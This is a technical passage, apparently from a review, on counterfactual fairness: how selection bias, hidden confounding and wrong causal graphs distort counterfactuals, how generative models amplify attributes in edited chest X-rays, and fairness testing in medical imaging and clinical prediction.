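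To isolate the effect of selection, they grant that sex at birth is close to random in the whole population. They do not grant this for race, which is correlated at birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. They then prove that a model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals for a selected dataset only if ignorability also holds among the people selected. Writing S = 1 for being in the dataset, this requires

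P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′).

In words, a person's chance of selection, relative to the average for their group, would have to be the same if they had belonged to the other group. A census and a random sample both meet this condition. Otherwise, the influences of group and features on selection would have to cancel exactly, which is unlikely.

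The condition fails for the Adult dataset of US census records. Women make up 33% of the dataset but 50.9% of the population, so they entered it at about 0.475 times the rate of men. The compilers kept everyone in the census records who met certain rules, such as working more than zero hours, so a woman who met the rules was certain to be included. For the condition to hold, her chance of inclusion had she been a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 210%, which is impossible. No model of the usual kind can therefore give correct counterfactuals about sex for these data. Fawkes and colleagues note that two earlier studies of path-specific effects used Adult and relied on assumptions that this result rules out.

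A predictor that is fair according to such a model still has demographic parity, meaning its predictions have the same distribution in both groups of the dataset. The developer's score in the arrest example averages 0.3 in each group. The truly fair score, 0.1 times the real U, averages 0.2 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, because the people in the dataset really do differ in U. Equal averages can therefore result from the model's error. Demographic parity also doesn't imply counterfactual fairness, as Silva shows in reply to a paper that had claimed the two were equivalent. Model 2 in the coin example has demographic parity but isn't counterfactually fair.

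Silva agrees with Fawkes and colleagues that selection bias is extremely important, and adds that it can change between training and use. But Silva rejects their claim that counterfactual fairness requires analysts to treat every cause of a sensitive attribute as sensitive too.

Fawkes and colleagues describe a law-school applicant whose disability halves the hours she can study, but who finishes college and does well on the LSAT. She is probably exceptional and, without the disability, would have outscored most applicants. The usual model would instead give her the counterfactual scores of an average applicant without the disability, so a predictor that is fair by that model would treat her as average.

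Silva replies with an example of two applicants who have the same score, only one of whom is disabled. If the disability never raises scores, the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high without it, and the other applicant would have scored no higher with it. A fair predictor that increases with both the actual and the counterfactual score must therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

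This reply still allows a tie, and selection can produce one. Suppose the disability lowers a person's score by 10 points, but the disabled people who apply would score 10 points higher on average than other applicants if they were not disabled. The two groups then have equal average scores, so the model learns that the disability has no effect and gives the disabled applicant no credit for overcoming it. Silva's argument shows what correct counterfactuals would achieve, but the objection is about the counterfactuals a model learns from selected data.

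If the analyst knows how the selection works, a fair predictor need not be less accurate. Anthis and Veitch consider datasets in which the sensitive attribute and the outcome are correlated only because of selection. For example, a hospital may have laboratory results mainly for people who are ill or well-off, which makes wealth and disease correlated in its records even if they are unrelated in the population. Anthis and Veitch prove that if the disease is equally common in the selected data and the unselected population, the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the selected data is also the most accurate of all predictors in the population. But their theorem assumes that the true counterfactuals are known, so it does not cover a predictor built on a model that selection has distorted.

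### Hidden confounding

A generator can learn a real pattern and still wrongly predict the results of an intervention. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) gives the example of a policymaker who wants to know what medical records would look like if everyone received a new treatment. Treatment was scarce, so doctors gave it to sicker patients first. A model trained only on the treated patients' records will generate outcomes that are too pessimistic.

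They demonstrate the problem with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by asking what the pictures would look like if everyone smiled. Women make up 65% of the smiling faces, 52% of the unsmiling ones and 58% of all the faces. A model that learns only from smiling faces will therefore generate too many women.

Their remedy uses two auxiliary models. One estimates how likely a person was to smile given the recorded attributes, and the other generates a smiling face for given attributes. Together they correct the bias even if one of them is wrong. On CelebA, the method reduced a standard measure of distance between generated and real faces by 14%. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, extend the theory from yes-or-no interventions to others, such as changes of dose. They warn that a generator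 trained mainly on scans of younger patients who respond to a treatment may wrongly show the same doses working in older patients.

DoubleGen can correct only for confounders recorded in the data. Suppose that, in the arrest example, growing up poor adds one arrest, and segregation has left 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 in poor families. If the data do not include poverty, it becomes part of the noise, which is then no longer independent of the group. Even without selection bias, the average gap in arrests is 2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.4, and the model attributes all of it to group membership, so its counterfactuals remove 0.4 arrests too many. This overstates the discrimination, whereas the selection in the earlier version understated it. Sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a conclusion, but not whether one exists.

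### A wrong causal graph

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses a program to predict fraud from income, which is scaled from 0 to 1. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. If being an immigrant lowers income by 0.2, the counterfactual Bob, who is an immigrant, has an income of 0.7, and the auditor checks whether his predicted risk is higher. If the causal graph has no arrow from nationality to income, his counterfactual income stays at 0.9 and the program passes automatically.

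*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when developers train a predictor under a wrong causal graph. In its example, the task is to predict salary. Race influences education, which influences salary, which in turn influences the choice of car.

- **Reversed arrow:** The analyst believes that the car influences the salary. The car then looks like a non-descendant of race, so the predictor may use it freely, although it carries the effect of race on salary.
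- **Missing arrow:** One racial group makes up only 10% of the data, and the fitted model misses the effect of race on education. The predictor then uses education as if race did not affect it.

The researchers tested both mistakes on simulated data, where they knew the true equations. The sensitive attribute had four values, covering 50%, 40%, 5% and 5% of the people, with much stronger effects in the two small groups. Of the two existing methods they compared, one predicts from inferred noise and variables assumed not to descend from the attribute, and the other penalises differences between predictions for actual and counterfactual records. To measure unfairness, they generated true counterfactuals and calculated how far apart the predictions were for different values of the attribute, with zero being perfectly fair.

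| Mistake and groups compared | Method | Gap with true graph | Gap with wrong graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed arrow, average over all pairs | Inferred noise | 3.07 | 3.79 |
| | Penalty | 3.32 | 3.84 |
| Missing arrow, the two large groups | Inferred noise | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| | Penalty | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| Missing arrow, largest group and a small one | Inferred noise | 2.55 | 3.62 |
| | Penalty | 2.84 | 3.98 |

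The missing arrow raised the gap by about 40% in the comparison with a small group but by less than 20% between the large groups, so it most affected the people with the least data about them. The reversed arrow lowered prediction error by 2% to 3% because the predictor could use an extra variable that helped predict the outcome, so a developer who chose between the graphs by accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

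Ma and colleagues propose a method, CLAIRE, that needs no graph. It encodes each record as a list of numbers that must have the same distribution in every group, and then decodes the list with a different sensitive attribute. In the reversed-arrow simulation, its gap was about 2.6, smaller than that of either older method even when they used the true graph. CLAIRE also did well on the law-school and Adult data, but there the researchers took the "true" graphs from earlier papers, so the result shows agreement with those graphs. Requiring the encoded numbers to have the same distribution in every group is also a form of ignorability. In the arrest example with selection, CLAIRE would therefore again learn an effect of 1 instead of 2.

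Most other methods still require the analyst to supply a graph. Kher and colleagues, for instance, use the same one as earlier work. Algorithms can generate candidate graphs from data, but ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and several may fit the data equally well. Valério and colleagues therefore resample the data 100 times, collect all the graphs that the algorithm generates within limits set by the analyst, and repeat the audit with each. The spread of the results shows how much the audit's conclusion depends on the graph.

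The analyst's constraints on the causal graph can still determine the result. In a simulation with two features, Valério and colleagues ruled out any arrow from the sensitive attribute to the first feature. The share of decisions that switched with the attribute fell, and the spread of the estimates stayed narrow. An analyst who wrongly ruled out such an arrow would underestimate discrimination, and the estimate would look precise.

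## Can the model add bias that the data did not contain?

A generative model can add bias by distorting counterfactuals, even if its training data are unbiased and the causal graph is correct. The best-documented distortion is attribute amplification, in which the model makes the requested change but also strengthens attributes that should have stayed the same. For example, a chest X-ray edited to change the patient's race may also show more severe disease.

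Amplification can make a fairness test give the wrong result. Suppose an auditor gives a diagnostic program a scan with a mild pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and the program puts the probability of disease at 0.65. The auditor then changes the patient's race with a generator that also enlarges the effusion, and the output rises to 0.85. The program seems to react to race, although it only reacted to the extra fluid. The test can also miss a real bias. If the program scores patients of the second race 0.2 lower for the same effusion, the extra fluid cancels the difference and the program passes.

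Researchers have traced bias amplification to two techniques, one used in training and one in generation. Developers introduced both to make the requested change more visible.

### Training that rewards certainty

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used counterfactual fine-tuning to make their image model respond to a changed attribute. They first trained the image model and one classifier per attribute on real images. They then changed attributes at random, generated the counterfactual images and passed them to the classifiers. The classifiers stayed fixed while the image model learned to produce images that they classified as having the right attributes. A constraint kept the model from fitting real images worse than before.

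Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, found that this stage causes amplification. In their account, fine-tuning minimises

L = − Σₖ log qₖ(ãₖ | x̃)

where x̃ is the generated image, ãₖ is the value that attribute k should have in it, and qₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to that value. The sum includes the attributes that nobody changed.

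One example is a patient with a mild effusion, whose real scan gets a disease probability of 0.65 from the classifier. The recorded label is "hard", meaning that it marks the disease only as present. If the image model changes the patient's race and the classifier's probability stays at 0.65, the disease term of the loss is −ln 0.65, or 0.43. The model can reduce this to 0.05 by drawing an effusion that the classifier rates at 0.95, so training favours a more obvious effusion. For a healthy patient, the same term favours removing faint signs of disease. The loss rewards this exaggeration even if the causal graph correctly shows no effect of race on disease.

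### How much the X-rays changed

Xia and colleagues measured the effect on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, using 62,336 images for training and 30,535 for testing. They assumed that race, sex and disease were independent, so changing one should not affect the other two. They did not test age, because it influences the disease.

They measured the AUC (area under the curve) of classifiers trained on real images. For a disease classifier, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

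A higher AUC on generated images than on real ones is a fault here, even though a higher AUC is usually better. It means the generator has made ill and healthy patients easier to tell apart. The disease classifier reached only 94.2% on real scans because some effusions are faint and some healthy lungs look suspicious. These cases should remain ambiguous when the generator changes the patient's sex.

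| Attribute changed | Attribute classified | Real images | No fine-tuning | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Disease | 94.2 | 94.0 | 97.8 | 94.5 |
| Disease | Race | 93.8 | 93.7 | 97.3 | 93.8 |
| Race | Disease | 94.2 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 94.3 |
| Race | Race | 93.8 | 68.9 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Disease | Disease | 94.2 | 70.6 | 97.9 | 98.1 |

After fine-tuning with hard labels, changing the sex in an image raised the disease AUC 3.6 points above its value on real images, and changing the disease raised the race AUC by 3.5 points. Without fine-tuning, both AUCs stayed within 0.2 points of their values on real images, but the requested changes of race and disease were often not visible.

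The AUC can understate the problem because it depends only on how patients rank. If an ill patient's score rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the AUC changes only if that patient now ranks above more healthy patients. The AUC is also a poor measure of the amplification of sex, since the sex classifier already scored 99.6% on real images and could hardly score higher.

### Soft labels

The researchers' remedy, soft counterfactual fine-tuning, uses the classifier's estimate for the real image as the target for any attribute that should not change:

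1. Change an attribute and generate the counterfactual image.
2. Use the causal graph to find the attributes that the change should not affect.
3. Run the classifiers on the original image and record their probabilities for those attributes.
4. Train the image model to reproduce these probabilities in the counterfactual, while keeping hard labels for the changed attribute and anything it influences.

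For the patient with the mild effusion, the target is now 0.65 instead of 1. With the usual classification loss, a counterfactual rated at 0.65 has a loss of 0.65 and one rated at 0.95 has a loss of 1.08, so exaggerating the effusion now raises the loss instead of lowering it.

When sex was changed, soft labels reduced the rise in disease AUC from 3.6 points to 0.3. When disease was changed, they reduced the rise in race AUC from 3.5 points to 0.0. The changed attributes still have hard labels and are still exaggerated. For example, after race was changed, the race classifier scored 98.7%, about 5 points higher than on real patients.

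These scores come from classifiers, and a generator can learn to score well on the particular classifiers that guided its training. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) therefore used different classifiers for guidance and for scoring in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*. Xia and colleagues added the reverse test: they trained new classifiers only on counterfactuals, using as many images as in the real training set, and tested them on real scans.

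| Training images | Fine-tuning | Race AUC | Sex AUC | Disease AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | none | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race changed | hard | 81.6 | 98.3 | 92.2 |
| Race changed | soft | 81.2 | 99.6 | 93.8 |
| Sex changed | hard | 75.4 | 79.6 | 89.8 |
| Sex changed | soft | 92.4 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| Disease changed | hard | 77.6 | 95.2 | 88.8 |
| Disease changed | soft | 91.8 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

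The existing sex classifier scored 99.8% on the hard-label images with a changed sex. But a new classifier trained on those images reached only 79.6% on real patients, less than the 82.2% reached by one trained on images made without any fine-tuning. The hard-label images exaggerated signs of sex that are less clear in real scans.

Soft labels did better than hard ones in almost every comparison, but they protected the rest of the image much better than they improved the requested change. With soft labels, the attributes that should have stayed the same came within 2 points of the real-image result. For the changed attributes, classifiers trained on soft-label images fell short of that result by 12.6 points for race, 9.6 for sex and 4.2 for disease, and for race soft labels were no better than hard ones.

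### Is the extra correlation really an error?

A reviewer of the 2024 paper asked whether a model should suppress such side effects, since unrecorded causes, perhaps genetic ones, might link sex to disease. Xia and colleagues replied that the assumed graph could be wrong, but a model should follow it once the analyst has chosen it.

Before fine-tuning, changing a patient's sex left the disease AUC almost unchanged, so the later rise came from the fine-tuning and not from a link that the model had learned from the data. The error also doesn't fit a biological link between sex and disease, because hard labels push ill patients towards looking more ill and healthy patients towards looking healthier, whichever way the program changes the patient's sex.

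Steering a model's training with another network can cause side effects even without yes-or-no labels. *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) changed the area of soft plaque, hard plaque or the open channel in scans of coronary arteries. It steered the training with a network that estimates each area from the whole image. When it changed the soft plaque, the average error in the channel's area rose from 5.75 to 12.59 square millimetres, although the channel should have stayed the same.

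They suspect that the estimating network had learned misleading correlations, such as using the brightness of one structure to help estimate another, and had passed them on to the image model. They replaced it with a network that outlines each structure and calculated the area from the outline. This reduced the channel's error to 6.32 and made the requested change more accurate.

### One guidance weight for every attribute

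Diffusion models can amplify attributes without any such fine-tuning. The usual form of guidance is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, the program sometimes replaces the list of attributes with a blank, so that one network learns to estimate the noise in an image both with and without knowing the attributes. During generation, the program combines the two estimates at every step:

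ε_guided = ε(x, blank) + ω [ε(x, c) − ε(x, blank)]

Here x is the current noisy image, c is the full list of attributes and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The guidance weight ω is 1 for ordinary generation. A weight of 3 triples the difference that the attributes make.

The fault that Xia and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper is that c contains every attribute, so the weight strengthens all of them. Guidance favours images in proportion to

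p(x) × p(c | x)^ω

where p(c | x) is the probability that an image like x has the listed attributes. Consider again the patient with the mild effusion whose race is changed. Suppose that two candidate images are equally realistic and show the new race equally well, but one shows the effusion with a probability of 0.65 and the other with 0.95. Ordinary generation favours the more obvious effusion by a factor of 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5. With ω = 3, the factor is 1.5 cubed, or about 3.1 before rounding the ratio. The request for a new race has made a worse effusion more likely.

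The causal graph does not prevent this. It determines which values go into c and correctly leaves the disease at its old value, but the formula then strengthens that value along with the changed one.

### Separate weights

Factored classifier-free guidance splits the attributes into groups with separate weights. In the main version, c₁ contains the changed attribute and everything it influences, c₂ contains the rest, and the program leaves the other group blank in each:

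ε_factored = ε(x, blank) + ω₁ [ε(x, c₁) − ε(x, blank)] + ω₂ [ε(x, c₂) − ε(x, blank)]

With ω₁ = 3 and ω₂ = 1.2, the preference for the more obvious effusion in the example falls from 3.1 to about 1.6. The method needs no special training objective, but it runs the network three times per step instead of twice. The network also never saw a partly blank list in training. Xia and colleagues noticed no systematic errors from this, but warn that it could matter more with many groups or large weights.

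The derivation assumes that the groups are conditionally independent given the noisy image, so that

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x).

In other words, once the noisy image is known, one group of attributes gives no further information about the other. This may not hold even if the attributes are independent among patients. Suppose a noisy scan shows a haze that either breast tissue or fluid (an effusion) could produce. Learning that the patient is male then makes an effusion more likely, even if sex and effusion are unrelated in the population. Xia and colleagues advise keeping strongly entangled attributes in one group, but that is impossible if one must change and the other must not.

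They tested the method on faces, mammograms and chest X-rays, and measured changes in AUC relative to generation with a weight of 1. For faces, the attributes were smiling, sex and youth. When they changed the smile with a global weight of 3, the AUC rose by 12.3 points for smiling, but also by 11.7 for youth and 3.0 for sex. In one picture, the person also looked older and gained glasses. With separate weights of 3 and 1.2, the AUC rose by 13.1 points for smiling and fell by 1.0 for youth and 1.5 for sex.

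Factored guidance also recovered the original images more accurately after the smile was changed and then changed back, with an average pixel error of 0.177, compared with 0.263 for the global weight.

For mammograms, the attributes were breast density and the presence of circular skin markers, which are stuck on before the scan. Changing the density with a global weight of 3 raised the AUC for the markers by 5.3 points, and one example showed extra circles. Factored guidance changed the density slightly more and lowered the marker AUC by 1.3 points.

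### Too strong or too weak?

Generation with a weight of 1 is a convenient baseline, but it is not the same as real images. The X-ray results look different when the classifier's scores on real scans are included:

| Attribute changed | Attribute classified | Real images | Weight 1 | Global weight 3 | Factored, 3 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Sex | 99.1 | 92.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Sex | Race | 86.4 | 75.6 | 92.9 | 74.5 |
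| Sex | Disease | 93.8 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 89.4 |
| Disease | Disease | 93.8 | 80.8 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Disease | Race | 86.4 | 78.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Disease | Sex | 99.1 | 94.6 | 99.9 | 95.2 |

The comparison is approximate, because the counterfactual scores come from a balanced subset of 1,500 images. But it suggests that a weight of 1 already blurs the attributes that should stay the same. Global guidance then makes them easier to recognise than in the real images, while factored guidance leaves them harder to recognise. After a change of sex, race is about 6 points too easy to recognise with global guidance and about 12 points too hard with factored guidance, and either error could lead to a wrong result in a fairness test.

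A different second weight would help, but one value does not suit every attribute. With a weight of 2.5 for sex, the race AUC came close to its real-image level at a second weight of 2.0, while the disease AUC was already close to its own at 1.5. The method allows a separate weight for each attribute, but this requires another run of the network per step. Developers currently choose the weights by trial and error.

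The choice of baseline also affects the comparison with soft labels. The 2026 paper reports that after a change of sex, the unintended shift was 5.7 points for soft fine-tuning and 0.6 for factored guidance. Both figures match the increase in disease AUC from the diffusion model's 88.8% at weight 1. Soft fine-tuning therefore scored 94.5%, the 2024 result that was 0.3 points above real images, while factored guidance scored 89.4%, about 4 points below them. Compared with real images, soft fine-tuning preserved the disease better.

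*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still uses a single global guidance weight. It compares several ways of editing celebrity photographs with one diffusion-type model, all with a weight of 2. It scores how well the requested attribute appeared and how closely the result resembled the original, but not whether other attributes became stronger. A metric in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* (Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates the intended change from amplification, but it needs a known correct image.

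Vishnubhatla and colleagues also found a failure that neither of their scores detected. For many requests, the model produced much the same face regardless of who was in the original photograph. These images show the requested attribute, but they are no longer counterfactuals about the person photographed.

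## What has been found in medical imaging and clinical prediction?

A biased diagnostic model that passes a faulty counterfactual test can go on to miss disease in one group of patients. Faulty tests are hard to avoid because disease rates and access to care often differ between groups.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recount a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that a widely used risk program gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. This happened because the program used the predicted cost of care as a measure of need. A generative model trained on such records could learn the same pattern. Changing a patient's race from Black to white in that model would then raise the cost of their care without making them sicker. According to *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), predicting an index that combined health and cost, instead of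 cost alone, reduced the racial bias by 84% with the same model design and inputs.

In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues adapted a text-to-image model to chest X-rays without giving it a causal graph. When they asked it to make an enlarged heart normal in size, it also removed the patient's pacemaker. Enlarged hearts and pacemakers often occur together, but a patient with a normal heart size may need a pacemaker for another reason. The model scored higher than a causal generative model on making the requested changes, but that score did not reflect the side effect.

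### Three ways to edit a chest X-ray

A causal graph could prevent such side effects if it is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much it helps, using about 187,000 images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. In their graph, age influences pleural effusion, and both influence lung volume. Patients with an effusion averaged 63.1 years old and the others 58.7, and the researchers assumed for the experiment this link is causal. Sex affects the image but has no arrows to or from the other variables.

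They compared deterministic, undirected and causal versions of one generative model. Suppose the program removes an effusion from an older patient's scan:

- The deterministic version keeps the recorded age and lung volume.
- The causal version lets the lungs expand, because the fluid was compressing them, but keeps the age.
- The undirected version also tends to make the patient younger, because patients without an effusion are younger on average.

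The edited images mostly behaved this way. When the program changed the effusion, the apparent age was off by an average of 3.5 years in the deterministic version, 3.8 in the causal one and 9.7 in the undirected one. The first two figures are probably close to the measurement limit, since the apparent age was off by about 3 years even when the program was set to produce a particular age.

When the program changed the lung volume but kept effusion fixed in the model, the effusion still appeared or disappeared in about 30% of the deterministic and causal images and in 56% of the undirected ones.

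### Removing a false link between sex and disease

The researchers then tested whether synthetic images could correct a biased training set. They selected X-rays so that, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. A classifier trained on these images can learn to predict disease partly from a patient's sex, which fails on ordinary patients.

They trained each generative model on the same biased images and made one synthetic image for every real one, with the proportions reversed so that effusions were equally common in both sexes in the combined set. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unselected scans. They also varied the strength of the bias and the share of images with labels, using the generative model to predict the missing labels.

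Across all 21 settings, the classifier's average AUC was 78.9% without synthetic images. Counterfactual images raised it to 79.8% with the deterministic version, 81.5% with the undirected version and 81.7% with the causal version. The table averages the results over four levels of bias, from no correlation between sex and disease to 95% healthy men and 95% ill women.

| Images with labels | No synthetic images | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
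|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| 20% | 81.7 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.1 |

With all labels present, the three versions differed by about one point at most. With fewer labels, the undirected and causal versions performed almost equally well, and both did better than the deterministic one. The benefit therefore seems to come from specifying which variables are related, and hardly at all from the direction of the arrows between them. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that age and lung volume supplied information lost with the missing labels.

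No method helped much when sex and disease were perfectly correlated, with every man healthy and every woman ill. The classifier scored 50.3% without synthetic images, about the same as guessing, and no method raised this above 53%. Such a dataset contains no ill men or healthy women, so a generative model cannot learn from it which features indicate the disease and which indicate the patient's sex.

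The researchers also generated new images instead of editing real ones. These gave slightly higher average AUCs of 80.7%, 82.2% and 82.3% for the three versions. Counterfactuals looked more realistic and tended to work better when most images had labels. When few had labels, the new images were more useful because they varied more, while the counterfactuals were all variations on the same few scans.

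### The effect on age groups

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Ibrahim and colleagues trained classifiers on biased CheXpert images, 10% of them labelled, together with synthetic images that balanced disease between the sexes. They tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a different hospital, and measured the gap in AUC between the age groups with the best and worst results.

| Synthetic images | AUC with counterfactuals | Age gap with counterfactuals | Age gap with new images |
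|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Deterministic | 89.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Undirected | 89.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Causal | 89.7 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

All three versions reduced the age gap, but the undirected one reduced it least. It changes the age to match the disease, so its synthetic patients are mostly either young and healthy or old and ill, which strengthens the correlation between age and disease. The other two versions don't change the age, so they also produce healthy old patients and ill young ones.

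The causal version had no clear advantage over keeping the age fixed. Its age gap was slightly larger with counterfactuals and slightly smaller with new images. The gap between the sexes, which the synthetic images were meant to reduce, fell only from 2.1 points to about 2 in every case.

### Reversing the arrows

Nobody knows the true causal graph behind a chest X-ray, so the researchers used coloured handwritten digits, whose equations they had written, to study the effect of a wrong graph. With the correct graph, the causal version was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, at every edit. When they reversed the arrows in the model but kept the same data, the causal version did only as well as the worse of the other two in each comparison. They conclude that deterministic or undirected editing may be preferable when the graph is uncertain.

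Reversing every arrow is an extreme mistake, and the researchers did not repeat the test on X-rays, so the harm from a more ordinary error there is unknown. The X-ray results also don't confirm the assumed graph. Since sex has no arrows to the other variables in that graph, a deterministic edit of sex is the same as a causal one. The experiments therefore give little guidance on attributes such as race, which may affect disease through access to care. They concern training sets, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave testing finished diagnostic models to future work.

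Other studies disagree about how synthetic training images affect gaps between groups. *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined newly generated X-rays with edits of real ones that changed either the disease or the demographic attribute while holding the other fixed. Compared with the common approach of generating images by disease alone, this mixture reduced the largest AUC gap between races on MIMIC-CXR by 2.8 points (44%) and the gap between age groups by 3.8 points (36%). The average AUC rose by only 0.1 points.

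*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* reports that initial training on synthetic X-rays improved accuracy in nearly every group, but that the gap between the best and worst groups hardly changed on MIMIC data. Synthetic images can therefore help patients in the worst-served group even if the gap stays the same.

### Testing a diagnostic model's reliance on race

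Neural networks can often recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which doctors cannot do. A diagnostic model may therefore use race without anyone noticing. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, built a statistical test for this:

1. An encoder compresses the scan into a list of numbers.
2. A second network shifts these numbers so that they reveal as little as possible about race.
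3. A diffusion model turns the shifted numbers back into scans, one each for an Asian, a Black and a white patient.
4. The diagnostic model classifies the three scans, and a statistical test over many patients checks whether its answers depend on race.

This is a deterministic edit, so it can show whether a diagnostic model reacts to racial cues in an image, but not what scan the patient would have had if race had affected their access to care.

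The researchers first tried the test on simulated data, where they could calculate the true counterfactuals. They trained 1,000 classifiers and measured how often changing the attribute left each one's expected prediction the same. They counted a classifier as biased if this happened in less than 80% of cases. The test flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of the rest. Some of the latter flags may be justified, because a classifier just above the threshold still changes its prediction in almost a fifth of cases.

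They then tested 100 disease classifiers on CheXpert and 100 on MIMIC-CXR, covering five diseases. The test flagged 96.3% of the biased classifiers on CheXpert and 95.7% on MIMIC-CXR, along with 15.3% and 14.7% of the least biased ones. Tests based on demographic parity or equal detection rates were less consistent, and they can also flag an accurate model simply because a disease is more common in one group.

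The X-ray figures are weaker evidence than the simulated ones. No true counterfactuals exist for real patients, so Ma and colleagues used a proxy measure to decide which classifiers were biased. They calculated it from the same numbers that the test uses, which are meant to contain no information about race. If those numbers still contain such information, or have lost information about disease, the proxy and the test can both be wrong at the same time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is limited and makes their evaluation less certain.

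Ma and colleagues checked the generated images in several ways. A separate classifier recognised the requested race in 89% to 94% of them. Another, trained to tell real scans of healthy patients from generated ones, reached an AUC of only 51% to 58%. These checks do not measure whether signs of disease stayed the same, which is where attribute amplification would appear. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that changes in these signs could mislead the test, and recommend that radiologists inspect the images.

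Some groups are too small to test reliably even without counterfactuals. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) gives an example with only 51 real test images. A classifier's AUC on those images was 87.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 93%. On a larger set of 211 images, the AUC was 78.3%, below that interval.

Synthetic patients can enlarge such test sets, but their value depends on the generator. Across sex, race and age groups, AUC estimates from CompDiff's images differed from the real values by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 6.9 and 8.3 for two other generators. Errors of 7 or 8 points are about as large as the age gap that Ibrahim and colleagues were trying to reduce. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) reports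 a better result for its generator, whose images produced the same ranking of patient groups as a large real test set.

### Explaining a prediction without a generator

Counterfactual scans can also show a doctor what would have changed a diagnosis. But if a generative model makes the scan, it may be unclear whether a visible change reflects what the diagnostic model relied on or how the generator tends to produce images. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) therefore use no generative model.

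To explain why a model classified a scan as healthy, one program finds a similar scan that the model classified as diseased and identifies the pixels that led to that classification. It then shifts the pixel values in a small region of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the model's classification changes. The altered scan need not look like a real disease. If a medically meaningless change alters the diagnosis, the diagnostic model has a fault. But the method only explains one model's behaviour, and does not show how the patient would have looked if they had belonged to another group.

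### Counterfactual patient records

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) applied counterfactual fairness to clinical prediction, using the records of 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford. They predicted from earlier records whether a patient would die in hospital or stay for at least seven days.

They changed the fairness criterion to suit medicine, where both overestimating and underestimating a risk can harm the patient. Original counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction in both groups, even if the patient's outcome would have differed. Pfohl and colleagues require this only when the outcome would have been the same:

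P(Ŷ(a) | X = x, Y(a) = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) | X = x, Y(a′) = y, A = a)

Here Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have had in group a. If a patient would have died as a man but survived as a woman, the two predictions may differ.

The researchers used a variational autoencoder to generate the counterfactual records and outcomes, assuming that the sensitive attribute and a hidden variable together produce everything in the record. They then trained a predictor with a penalty for giving a patient and their counterfactual different predictions when both had the same outcome.

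For race, the fairer predictor of long stays lost little accuracy, with an AUC of about 84% instead of 85%. The AUC for predicting deaths fell from 89% to 80% under the strongest penalties. Only 2.3% of patients died, so that model had far fewer cases to learn from. Without the penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other lowered the predicted risk of a long stay, and changing another patient's race to Black raised it. Even modest penalties greatly reduced these differences.

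Pfohl and colleagues warn that the counterfactuals are not identifiable, so a predictor that is fair within the learned model may still be unfair to real patients. In training, they also pushed the hidden variable towards the same distribution in every group. This assumes a form of ignorability, which is doubtful for hospital records because they include only people who were admitted.

### When admission itself depends on the group

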